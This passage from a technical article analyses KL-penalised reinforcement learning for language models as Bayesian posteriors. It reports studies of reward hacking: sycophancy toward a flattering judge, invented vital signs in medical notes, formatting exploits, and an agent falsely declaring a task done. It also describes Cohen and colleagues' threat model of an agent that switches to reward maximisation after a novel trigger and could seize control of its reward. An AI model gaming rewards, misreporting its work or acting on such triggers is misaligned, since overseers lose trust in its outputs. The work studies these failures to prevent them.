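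That target was at fault. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so short answers tend to be more probable. An answer of ten tokens at 90 per cent each has a probability of 35 per cent, while a careful solution of 1,000 tokens at 99 per cent each has a probability of 0.004 per cent. Sharpening exaggerates the difference. In related runs that rewarded the model for high probability under the original model, the training score kept rising while the answers became shorter and less accurate. When Mittal and colleagues computed probabilities over a fixed length, which removed the advantage of stopping early, most of the collapse disappeared.

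These results count against the divergence as a general explanation. They fit better with another part of Korbak and colleagues' account, which separates choosing a target from approximating it, because here optimising a bad target more effectively made the model worse.

The penalty still helps in some conditions. Shah and colleagues trained models on answers from copies of the policy that were 5, 10 or 20 versions old. Training became unstable without a penalty, but $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss kept it stable. They note that regularly replacing the reference model can close the gap in performance, so the benefit may not depend on staying close to the original model. When the reward comes from a learned model, another reason for a penalty is that such a model is easier to fool than a mathematics checker.

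### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. A program draws $n$ answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. With $n=2$ in the sky example, the user gets the vague answer only if both draws are vague, which has a probability of 36 per cent. The other two answers have probabilities of 45 and 19 per cent. The average reward is 0.83, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.12 nats. The posterior with the same divergence has a β of about 1.5 and an average reward of 0.85.

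No policy with that divergence can do better than 0.85, because posteriors have the highest average reward for their distance from the reference model. Together they trace out an optimal curve of reward against divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that on this curve

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\Big).$$

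In the sky example at β = 1, the posterior gains 0.56 in reward, which is the sum of the two divergences (0.297 and 0.268) apart from rounding. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the result as disproving the older rule that reward grows with the square root of the divergence. That claim seems too strong, since the result and the rule agree when the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve.

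Their method draws the optimal curve without training anything. They sampled 10,000 answers per prompt from the reference model and reweighted them by exponentiated reward, and found that about 1,000 would have been enough. They then compared three methods with the curve, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summaries and a 7-billion-parameter model for safe answers. Best-of-n was on or near the curve for every $n$ from 1 to 10,000. The best runs of proximal policy optimisation and GRPO from an extensive search over settings were far below the curve at every divergence tested.

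This is the most direct evidence that common training methods miss the posterior. The trained models had moved far enough from the reference model to earn much more reward than they did, so much of that movement must have added little reward. Larger models or newer training methods may do better, but a developer who claims to have reached the posterior can now check that claim against the curve.

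A policy can lie near the curve without being the posterior. In the sky example, best-of-two gives the muddled answer 45 per cent of the time, while the posterior with the same divergence gives it 37 per cent, though their rewards are almost equal. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows when best-of-$n$ and the posterior agree. For a single choice with continuous rewards, they are identical only if the chance of a reward below a given level rises exponentially with that level, up to a maximum. For long texts, the divergence between them per token shrinks to zero if each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, the reward is a sum of local scores, and $n$ grows exponentially with length. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens requires about 22,000 samples and one of 500 tokens about $5\times10^{21}$.

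### How much of the ability was in the prior

If a trained model is a posterior, everything it does must have had some probability under the reference model. Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes already likely outputs more likely. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

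The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20 per cent of the time, so its pass@1 is 20 per cent and its pass@16 is 97 per cent. If training raises one problem to 90 per cent and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but pass@16 falls to 50 per cent. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that this pattern is frequent when models are trained on checkable answers, and that models often lose earlier skills as well.

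With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the exact posterior multiplies the prior odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every problem, so pass@k can't fall for any $k$. If pass@k does fall, the model doesn't match the posterior on those problems, though many people read the fall as a sign that training only reweighted the prior. The model may have collapsed onto a wrong method, or what it learned in training may not have carried over to new problems.

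Mittal and colleagues compared sharpening with training on a task reward. One of their sharpening methods was power sampling, proposed by Karan and Du in 2025, which leaves the model unchanged and repeatedly revises random parts of an answer to approximate samples from the sharpened distribution. On the 3-billion-parameter models, it sometimes did as well as training. Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.8 per cent on MATH-500 using power sampling with α = 4, compared with 66.9 after training on reward. On a second test, it scored 30.7 with power sampling and 27.2 after training.

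The next table shows results for the newer Qwen3-4B on two harder mathematics competitions, in per cent.

| Method | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.5 | 45.6 | 9.4 | 21.1 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 6.9 | 21.1 |
| Trained towards a sharpened copy, α = 1.25 | 35.2 | 62.2 | 15.3 | 28.9 |
| Trained on reward only | 40.9 | 66.7 | 16.6 | 32.2 |
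| Trained on reward, β = 0.0001 | 45.3 | 71.1 | 16.0 | 32.2 |

Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening is unreliable and can't account for the gains from task rewards. Task rewards have a clear advantage on AIME, but mild sharpening, which used no information about which answers were right, achieved most of the gain on HMMT and about half of it on AIME. The comparison with power sampling is also somewhat unfair. At α = 1, the sampler should reproduce the original model's accuracy, but it scored 22.4 per cent on AIME 2024 instead of 29.5, so it was losing accuracy for reasons unrelated to sharpening.

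Pass@16 rose in these runs, whereas Li and colleagues describe it often falling. For the 3-billion-parameter models, it changed little after training on reward. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, went from 87.5 to 87.9 per cent on MATH-500. Whether training narrows the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend on the model, the problems and the training method.

A rise in pass@16 doesn't show that the model gained a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@16 of 15 per cent. The posterior at β = 0.33 would multiply its odds of success by about 20, raising its accuracy to 17 per cent and its pass@16 to 95 per cent.

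At the values of β that developers often use, the requirement that a behavior already be in the prior hardly limits what an exact posterior could do. With β = 0.001, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$. A correct proof of 1,000 tokens, each of which the reference model would have chosen half the time, has a prior probability of about $10^{-301}$. The posterior would still give a correct proof almost every time.

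No training run can do this, because an algorithm can only reinforce answers it has sampled. Mittal and colleagues' longest runs made 512,000 attempts in total, eight at a time for each problem. A solution with an initial chance of one in a billion would almost certainly never have appeared unless earlier updates had made it more likely. What a trained model can do therefore depends heavily on which intermediate successes it sampled during training, and the formula for the posterior does not include them.

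## What staying close to the original model does and does not prevent

People usually justify keeping the KL penalty on safety grounds. The posterior retains many patterns from the human text the reference model was trained on, so they hope a faulty reward can do only limited harm.

Staying close to the reference model does give some protection. An answer that the reference model would never give stays impossible, and if rewards span a range $R$, no answer becomes more than $\exp(R/\beta)$ times as probable as before. Reward models usually learn from comparisons of answers written by a model similar to the reference model, so they should be most accurate on the kinds of answers it tends to give.

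Some other measures of distance would be worse. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a limit on total variation distance, which depends on the difference between two probabilities rather than their ratio. Under that limit, the best policy makes only reward-maximising actions more likely, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

But a KL divergence is an average, so even a limit of 1 nat can let very rare behaviour become common.

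### An overestimated reward counts as evidence

Suppose the reward $r(x)$ is the true value of an answer, $v(x)$, plus an error, $e(x)$. The posterior is then

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\exp\big(v(x)/\beta\big)\exp\big(e(x)/\beta\big).$$

The first two factors give the posterior for the true reward. The third updates again on the error, treating it as more evidence that the answer is good. At β = 0.25, overrating an answer by 1 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly rated answer by about 55. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage from a faulty reward grows exponentially as β falls.

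In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) computed an exact posterior of this kind. They gave Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions in which the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so its probabilities for those two answers determined the posterior. The reward came from the same model, prompted to act as a judge that favoured agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 37.7 per cent for the posterior at β = 0.25. Poor training can't explain the increase, because the researchers calculated the posterior directly.

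This fault differs from the optimism bias. The trivia task has no chance events after the model answers, so Levine's correction would change nothing. A policy that exploits a flattering judge earns exactly the reward its own calculation predicts, whereas one that counts on luck earns less than predicted. To detect the exploitation, a tester therefore has to compare the reward with what the designer wanted.

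Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score but doesn't improve, or even worsens, what the score is meant to measure.

### High reward at almost no divergence

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty can contain errors in the reward, and find that it depends on how often the reference model's answers get extreme scores. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given score shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the score rises, and light-tailed otherwise, as with a bell curve.

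They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference model as small as you like. A simplified version of one of their examples shows how. Suppose the reference model's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ of at least 1. For a given $t$, a new policy raises that probability to $1/t^{0.8}$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

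| Threshold $t$ | Chance of exceeding it, reference model | Chance of exceeding it, new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 2.5% | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 0.06% | 0.012 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.002% | 0.0005 | 24 |

Further down the table, the new policy gets closer to the reference model while its average score rises, because the scores of the extreme answers grow faster than their frequency falls. This can't happen with an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$. Each extra point of average score then requires about 1 nat of divergence from the reference model, however high the threshold.

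If the high scores are errors and true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model is hardly any better than that model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, the theorem describes only a huge score with no real improvement. Concluding that the policy would be disastrous requires a further assumption, such as that some rare answers do enormous harm.

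The policies in the table aren't posteriors. For a heavy-tailed reward, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is infinite at every β, so the posterior doesn't exist. Language models write texts of limited length, so strictly speaking every reward has a maximum and the posterior does exist, but it may put nearly all its probability on a few extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a fixed β would more often drive up both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at a target, because training can then raise the score by making the exploits more extreme and the ordinary answers worse.

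Conditioning on a high score has the same weakness. If the score's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required score eventually brings the average quality of the answers that reach it back down to the reference model's average.

If error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the posterior's average quality without limit.

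To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written mostly by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, though Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would move Llama 13.35 nats from its original distribution but raise its average reward by only about 0.026.

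That is reassuring about extreme scores, but not about whether errors are independent of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a learned reward eventually lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward is exact for unusually good or bad answers, but for those within 1 of the average it has a random error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet among answers that score 6 or more, mediocre ones with large errors outnumber excellent ones by over a million to one.

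Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked with imperfect rewards. This is another problem for Korbak and colleagues' argument that the penalty explains this success.

### When the prior is itself an imitator

A better reward wouldn't remove every problem, because the reference model may be a poor guide to what people would do. Cohen and colleagues distinguish the trusted people whose behaviour supplies the training data, the base model that imitates them, and the new policy that reinforcement learning produces. Pretraining keeps the divergence from the people to the base model small, and the penalty does the same for the divergence from the new policy to the base model, but neither limits the divergence from the new policy to the people.

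Suppose the people a base model imitates never take some action. The base model takes it once in 1,000 times because its training data can't rule the action out, but otherwise matches them, and the new policy behaves exactly like the base model. Developers control the divergence from the people to the base model, which is about 0.001 nats, and the divergence from the new policy to the base model, which is zero. The divergence from the new policy to the people is still infinite, because the new policy sometimes takes an action that they never take.

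Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It averages the predictions of every computer program that could describe the people's behaviour, giving more weight to programs that are shorter and that fit the data better. Each program has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximising reward. The two have made the same predictions so far, so they fit the data equally well, and the variant gets less weight only because it is longer.

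If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variants have at least about $2^{-20}$ of the weight of the originals. A reinforcement learning agent can wait for the event and then follow the variant, and its total KL divergence for the rest of its life will be at most about 14 nats. The trigger can be anything new that is easy to describe, and adding up rewards is a simple goal. Extra training data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened, which is provably an extraordinarily slow process.

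The result is most worrying if high reward is dangerous, for instance if the agent can get the maximum reward by taking control of how people assign it. Cohen and colleagues assume this for their worst case rather than deriving it from the KL penalty.

They looked for the same mechanism in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model. One copy wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent built on another copy wrote the teacher's. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small classifier. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

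With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, judged the teacher played by the original model better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent.

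An ordinary teacher would very rarely stay silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you". Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations ($e^{10}$ is about 22,026) includes a teacher who keeps staying silent. The 10-nat agent was therefore probably further from human teachers than from the model of them. The agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations, although the same budget allowed less divergence per token. A low average per token can be misleading because the total for the conversation is what matters.

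The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a simple pattern is easy to sustain once the agent has diverged from the original model enough to start it. The pattern in this case was silence, which was simple for reasons other than maximising reward. The evidence comes from a few runs, and the researchers excluded one 10-nat run in which the agent had learned too little.

Other imitators fail in the opposite direction. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks on expert demonstrations of robot tasks such as opening a door. Away from the demonstrated situations, the networks became almost certain of a single action, often a bad one. The KL penalty then pulled the new policy hard towards that action and made training unstable. Using a reference policy that became less certain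 in unfamiliar situations fixed this. So whether a penalty is too weak or too strong in a new situation depends on how the reference model generalises, which a developer can't tell from the value of β.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator for cases where the danger is too little restraint. It considers only the hypotheses about the demonstrator that remain plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose there are two possible actions, and three plausible hypotheses give the first a probability of 20, 5 and 0 per cent, and the second 80, 95 and 100 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the hypotheses equally would take the first action about 8 per cent of the time. The pessimistic imitator never takes the first action, takes the second 80 per cent of the time, and asks a human for help the other 20 per cent.

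If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the demonstrator by the same amount, which is the guarantee that was missing. Requests for help also become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to use a handful of networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that staying this close to human behaviour would limit what a very capable system could achieve.

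### Measurements with and without a KL penalty

In practice, a KL penalty often prevents a good deal of reward hacking, even though the theorems show limits to what it can guarantee. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The reward came either from an exact check of the answer or from a language model judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on test problems, which was 37.5 per cent before training.

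| Source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model judge | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without the KL penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy collapsed. In similar runs with a smaller model, the answers filled up with brackets and formatting tags, which the judge wrongly scored highly. The penalty prevented the collapse, but accuracy was still 17 points lower than with the exact check. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty made little difference to accuracy with the judge (24.2 per cent against 20.7) and lowered it with the exact check.

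Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation as an alternative. It penalises policies whose score would change sharply after a small change in the parameters, on the theory that sharp peaks in a learned reward are often mistakes. It doesn't refer to the original model. The researchers acknowledge that it could still fail if the reward is wrong across a broad region.

They also tried resetting the reference model to the current policy at intervals. With exact optimisation, several rounds of this have the same target as a single round at a lower β. In their summarisation tests, however, no fixed β matched the resets. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78.1 per cent of the time with resets and 62.2 per cent with a fixed penalty. If only the posterior mattered, the two approaches should have been interchangeable, so some of the protection must come from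 the path training takes.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that under the KL-penalised objective, the reward model's score can rise while true quality falls, especially when the reward model has learned from few preference comparisons.

### Chi-squared penalties and pessimism at run time

One reply is to keep the idea of staying close but measure distance differently. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak and recommend chi-squared divergence, the measure that describes how far imitating successful attempts moves a policy. The reason is a standard inequality:

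$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e(x)|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e(x)^2\big]}.$$

The second factor on the right is the reward model's typical error on the reference model's answers, which a developer can estimate. The first factor limits how much larger that error can be under the new policy. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalizes a policy for the reward error it might be exploiting, which is a form of pessimism. The second policy in the earlier table has a KL divergence of only 0.012 nats from the reference model, but a chi-squared divergence of about 400,000.

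Suppose an answer has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and mistakenly scores 1, while every other answer scores 0. At β = 0.1, the KL posterior gives the bad answer 69 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues' method mixes the two penalties, and at the same β its best policy gives that answer 0.09 per cent of the time. In general, the mixture lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of at most roughly $1+R/\beta$, compared with $\exp(R/\beta)$ under KL alone.

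Chi-squared preference optimisation changes one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio between the new and original models with the ratio plus its logarithm. With enough comparisons, the resulting policy is provably nearly as good as any policy whose answers the data cover well. Ordinary methods need data that cover every policy the network could represent. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The best penalty strength, β, also depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

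Like imitating successful attempts, the method also holds back rare, excellent answers, sometimes severely when the answers are long. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,025, whether it moved toward silence or toward better teaching. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) nevertheless found that chi-squared regularization often beat KL regularization across five environments, including training on human feedback.

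A developer can make the same choice at run time. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares rules that draw many answers and choose among them by reward. The KL rule weights answers by exponentiated reward, so at β = 0.1 an answer scoring 1 counts 148 times as much as one scoring 0.5. A chi-squared rule weights answers in proportion to reward, so the higher-scoring answer counts twice as much.

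In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 samples per question, the exponential rule and plain best-of-$n$ typically raised accuracy at first and then lowered it as the number of samples grew. The proportional rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The proposed method moves between the two rules according to how the scores for each prompt are distributed. It stays closer to the proportional rule when many answers score near the maximum, and closer to the exponential rule when few do. It generally reached higher accuracy than the proportional rule without the later decline. With fewer than about 50 samples, its estimate of the distribution can be unreliable.

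Drawing more samples can lower true reward, but it doesn't always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that noisy labels and smaller training sets made the decline worse, but that in some cases true reward fell or stayed flat, then rose suddenly at large sample sizes. A developer who tests only a few sample sizes could wrongly conclude that more sampling helps, or that it does harm.

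### Correcting the reward

All these penalties treat the reward's mistakes as fixed. The other approach is to find the mistakes before the posterior amplifies them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for averaging several reward models, but averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models share, and human labels may be needed to find it.

Dandapanthula and colleagues show that it matters which answers people label. In the trivia task, the original model rarely gave the wrong answers that the judge overrated, so labelling its typical answers missed most of the problem. After 256 such labels, the corrected judge still produced a posterior that was wrong more than 33 per cent of the time. They then chose answers to label using the posterior for the faulty judge, giving extra weight to its less likely outputs. With 256 of these labels, the error fell to 2.1 per cent,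 below the original model's 3.1 per cent.

The comparison was repeated on notes of medical appointments. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. A stronger model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The note-writer, a 4-billion-parameter model, was then trained with direct preference optimisation.

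| Note-writer | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling notes chosen by the new method | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both judges were given the same number of labels, and both runs used an objective derived from the KL penalty. Staying close to the original model didn't stop a rare kind of fabrication from becoming common, but eight better-chosen examples prevented this. The labels and quality scores came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so physicians still need to check the result.

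New exploits can also appear during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model periodically inspect answers as training proceeds and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. When they trained on the reward model alone in clinical counselling and creative writing, the reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The bad habits spread to most answers, and even to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and improved the benchmark results. The method still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

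## How the posterior changes when a model acts over many steps

Most of the posteriors so far were for a model that writes one answer and stops. A language model agent acts over many steps. If a user asks when a shop closes, the model writes a search query, reads the text a search engine returns, and writes another query or a reply. All of this goes into one transcript, but the model writes only part of it.

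The model writes action tokens, and tools and users supply observation tokens. The network assigns a probability to every next token, whoever writes it. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 50,000 terminal sessions, in which about 45 per cent of the tokens were observation tokens.

Write $a_t$ for what the model writes in turn $t$, $o_t$ for what comes back, and $s_t$ for the transcript before that turn. As a plain predictor of text, the reference model gives a whole transcript τ the probability

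$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)=\prod_t \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

As with single answers, multiplying the model's prior over transcripts by the exponentiated return and rescaling gives a posterior over transcripts. But that prior includes the model's predictions of what tools and users will write. Updating on success therefore makes helpful search results more probable, along with good queries, even though the model doesn't control what the search engine returns. This is the optimism bias again, and it is easy to miss here because the model predicts search results as text, just as it predicts its own queries.

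Ortega and colleagues note that control theory keeps the agent outside the probability model. It treats an action as an index that selects which distribution the observations come from, not as a random variable. A transcript model puts actions and observations into one distribution, so the developer has to separate them again.

### A tool call that usually fails

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model calls a tool half the time. Calling the tool gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and not calling it gives 0. Suppose also that the reference model predicts the tool's success rate correctly.

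The best policy the agent can follow weights each option by the exponential of its average reward. The weights are exp(0.5) = 1.65 for calling and 1 for not calling, so this policy calls the tool 62 per cent of the time. The transcript posterior instead uses the average of the exponentials, which is 0.25 × 7.39 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.60 for calling, so the probability of a call rises to 72 per cent. Successful calls account for 1.85 of the 2.60, so the posterior probability that a call succeeds is 71 per cent.

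| | Calls the tool | Calls that succeed | Average reward | KL divergence to the transcript posterior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Best reachable policy | 62% | 25% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Policy that copies the posterior's call rate | 72% | 25% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Transcript posterior | 72% | 71% | 1.03 | 0 |

No policy can produce the last row, because a policy controls how often it calls the tool but not how often the tool works. The smallest possible gap is 0.31 nats, and all but about 0.02 of it comes from the tool's results. Copying the posterior's call rate makes the gap slightly larger, because more transcripts then contain a call, and calls fail more often than they do under the posterior.

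Counting on luck happens to raise the average reward here, because the tool is worth calling and the reference model underuses it. But after we subtract the KL penalty, the copying policy does worse, at 0.26 against 0.28. If each call also reduces the reward by 0.6, calling the tool lowers the reward by 0.1 on average. The best reachable policy then calls the tool slightly less than half the time, while the probability of a call under the transcript posterior is still 59 per cent.

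The gap grows with the length of the run. It reaches 9.2 nats over 30 separate decisions like this one whose rewards add up, although the best policy for each decision stays the same. Even a perfectly trained agent would therefore be far from the transcript posterior on long runs.

The numbers also depend on how accurately the reference model predicts whether tool calls succeed. If it wrongly predicted that calls succeed half the time, the transcript posterior would assign a probability of 81 per cent to calling the tool and, given a call, 88 per cent to its success.

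### What masking fixes

Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning usually let a real or simulated environment supply the observations and mask the observation tokens, leaving them out of the loss. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, accordingly write the probability of a run as a product over action tokens only. The observations enter the context but "receive no probability".

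To see why this holds the dynamics fixed, compare the runs of a new policy π with those of the reference model in the same environment. As in Levine's variational correction, the environment's true probabilities cancel, leaving

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{runs of }\pi\,\|\,\text{runs of }\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

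A penalty on the action tokens alone therefore equals the exact KL divergence between the two sets of runs. The best policy under this penalty calls the tool 62 per cent of the time, so masking the other tokens makes that correction.

Developers mostly give practical reasons for masking text the policy did not produce out of the training loss. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, warns that an agent trained on every token would learn to reproduce rows from particular databases instead of learning when to look something up. *VerlTool* (2025) notes that training on text the current policy did not produce can make training unstable, and *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports sudden spikes in the gradient when the environment returned something unexpected. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the mask is easy to get wrong in real code, and recommends building it segment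 by segment during the run and having the program check it.

A mask doesn't remove the optimism if the developer has already discarded failures. Suppose the reference model produces 1,000 transcripts in the tool example, and the developer keeps every successful call and 13.5 per cent of everything else, the proportions that an exponential reward implies at β = 1. About 243 transcripts remain, of which 125 contain a successful call, 51 a failed call and 68 no call. A model that imitates every token calls the tool 72 per cent of the time and predicts success for 71 per cent of those calls. With a mask, training no longer teaches the false prediction, but the model still calls the tool 72 per cent of the time, because the mask doesn't change which transcripts the developer kept. Training also has to count the failed runs at full weight to hold the dynamics fixed.

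### Training a model to predict its tools

Two groups have put observation tokens back into the loss for a different purpose. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in a computer terminal. It adds a second loss to GRPO that trains the model to predict the terminal's output on all runs, including failed ones. This is not an update on success, so in the tool example a model trained this way would learn that calls succeed 25 per cent of the time.

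On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the extra loss raised pass@1 from 2.7 to 5.2 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 5.2 to 10.8 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. It also made the models much better at predicting the terminal's responses to another model's commands. GRPO alone barely changed these predictions, which is some evidence that masked reinforcement learning does not produce a transcript posterior, because such a posterior would predict better results than the terminal gives, although an average over many tokens could hide a small bias.

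Weighting the extra loss too heavily can also distort behaviour. At four times the usual weight, some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. This is possible because the model chooses which commands to run, even though it can't change how the terminal responds to them.

Zhang and colleagues added the same kind of loss at an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning on example sessions. They found that imitating only the actions made the model worse at predicting terminal output than before fine-tuning. Masking the terminal output removes it from the loss, but the model's predictions of it can still change because the same parameters produce both kinds of token. If the example sessions included only successes, training on the observations would make the model optimistic again, because it would learn the success rate of the filtered sessions.

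### A target that depends on what the agent cannot know

Su and colleagues describe another target that no policy can reach. In self-distillation, the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives extra information, such as a reference solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without that information. The student can't match them fully because some of the teacher's choices depend on the extra information. The transcript posterior has a similar fault because it includes tool results that the agent can't bring about.

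In one example, a model had to find the artist who appeared most often in a user's music recommendations. With an instruction that named the right source, the model fetched the recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the answer in two turns. After self-distillation, the model without the instruction had learned the instructed model's confidence but not what justified it. It also finished in two turns, but it queried the user's playlists instead, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned a value to.

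In the worst case, agents trained this way did worse than the untrained model. Su and colleagues instead put the instruction in the prompt for tasks that the agent mostly failed, kept it there during the update, and trained with ordinary GRPO. Their objective has no term that trains the model without the instruction to match the model with it. Average scores on two benchmarks were 7 to 58 per cent higher than with GRPO alone, depending on the model and benchmark.

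### What the log ratio measures when tools respond by chance

For a single answer, solving the posterior formula for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference probabilities, plus a constant for the prompt. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that this no longer works when responses are random. The reward for an action becomes

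$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V^*(s)-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big],$$

and the two models' probabilities don't reveal the soft values $V^*$. But the log ratio on its own still has an exact meaning:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, which is how much more the action is worth than the state in which the agent takes it. Oh and colleagues call it the progress advantage. Taking the logarithm of the best policy's formula gives the equation, which holds despite the randomness because $Q^*$ already averages over it.

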